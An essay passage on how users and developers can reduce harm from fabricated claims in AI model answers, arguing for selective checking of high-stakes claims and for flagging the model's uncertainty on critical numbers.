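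Suppose that 10 of 100 claims account for 90% of the harm that fabrications could do, and that every claim is equally likely to be false. A user who checks only those 10, with an 80% success rate, catches 8% of all fabrications but prevents 72% of the expected harm. Most fabrications get through because users don't doubt them, but this user can choose what to check just by knowing which claims matter.

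About half of the respondents in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they checked selectively. Selective checking fails when people check only the answers that seem strange or misjudge the stakes. A patient may not realise that a dose is the critical number in a page of advice, and a lawyer new to a field may not know which precedent the case depends on. Developers could help by marking such claims, even when they have no particular reason to think them false.

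Users also have a reason to be careful, because they often suffer the consequences of accepting a fabrication. But sometimes the consequences fall on someone else. A client may lose a case because a lawyer relied on a fabricated citation, and a patient may be harmed by a false summary that a doctor approved. Even users who would suffer from their own mistakes can't judge how careful to be if they have no idea how often the model is wrong on their kind of question.

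Developers can measure those error rates and use the uncertainty signals inside the model, while users know the stakes and sometimes the subject. A disclaimer with a generic reminder to check "important information" relies only on what users know. If it also flagged the model's uncertainty about the number 28.0, a buyer about to sign a contract for coke would have a reason to check that number in the table of fuel values.
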